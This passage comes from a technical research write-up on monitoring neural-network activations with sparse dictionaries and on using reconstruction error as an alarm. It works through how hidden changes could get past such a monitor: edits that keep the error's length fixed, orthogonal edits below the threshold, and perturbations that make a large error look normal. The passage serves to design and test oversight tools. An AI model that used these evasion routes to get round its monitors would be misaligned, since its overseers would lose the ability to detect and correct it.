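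The gap doesn't disappear, though, because the explanation of one input includes only the few components that matter on it, and the others remain in the network. A change to the input could leave the list of active components the same while one of the others starts to affect the output. This would be the counterpart of a latent-preserving change. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to switch the supposedly inactive components on and off in many combinations, including the worst ones, and check that the output stays the same. Braun and colleagues showed that the method works on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Later variants have eased both problems, but a method that recovers known mechanisms in a small network may still miss some in a large one.

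### Treating a large error as a warning

If some error always remains, a monitor could watch its size along with the latents. A latent-preserving change $d$ turns the error $e$ into $e + d$, so its squared length becomes

$$\|e + d\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2\,e \cdot d + \|d\|^2.$$

If an alarm sounds whenever the length of the reconstruction error exceeds a limit $r$, any hidden change that avoids the alarm must lie within distance $r$ of $-e$, where $e$ is the error before the change. This holds even when someone edits the activation directly. A dictionary with lower error on ordinary inputs helps because it allows a smaller $r$ without more false alarms.

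The results of Engels and colleagues suggest basing that limit on the error size predicted from each activation. This limit can be tighter than a fixed one, which would have to allow for the contexts that dictionaries always reconstruct badly. The prediction explains 70–95% of the variance in error size, so the remaining standard deviation is 22–55% of the original. It needs the whole activation, because simpler measures, such as the activation's length or the number of active latents, predicted error size much less well. However, editing an activation also changes its predicted error, so an attacker could add a perturbation that makes a large error look normal.

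The alarm also responds only to the error's length, not its direction. If $d = -2e$, the new error is $-e$, which has the same length as $e$, although the activation has moved by twice that length. If $d$ is at right angles to $e$, an alarm set at 1.5 times the usual squared error does not go off until the length of $d$ exceeds 71% of the length of $e$.

Direct evidence is scarce. The image attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B described earlier barely changed the error's size, but they probably worked mainly through the latents, so we can't infer from them how well the alarm would work against changes built to keep the latents fixed. A fair test would run the search for latent-preserving changes with and without a cap on the error's length, and compare how much each search changes the output.

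False alarms limit the method too. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand ordinary tokens would produce about one false alarm in every thousand-token text. Nobody can tell from an alarm what changed, because the error has no labels.

Monitoring only the nonlinear part of the error might work better than monitoring the whole error, because the background is smaller. With $B$ fixed, a latent-preserving change adds $d - Bd$ to the nonlinear part. This includes nearly all of $d$ in directions that the dictionary usually reconstructs well, where $Bd$ is close to zero, but very little of it in directions that the dictionary always ignores, where $Bd$ is close to $d$. Engels and colleagues suggest giving dictionaries a small dense channel for subspaces that resist sparse latents. A monitor could then track changes in those subspaces as well, though the channel's values would have no assigned interpretation.
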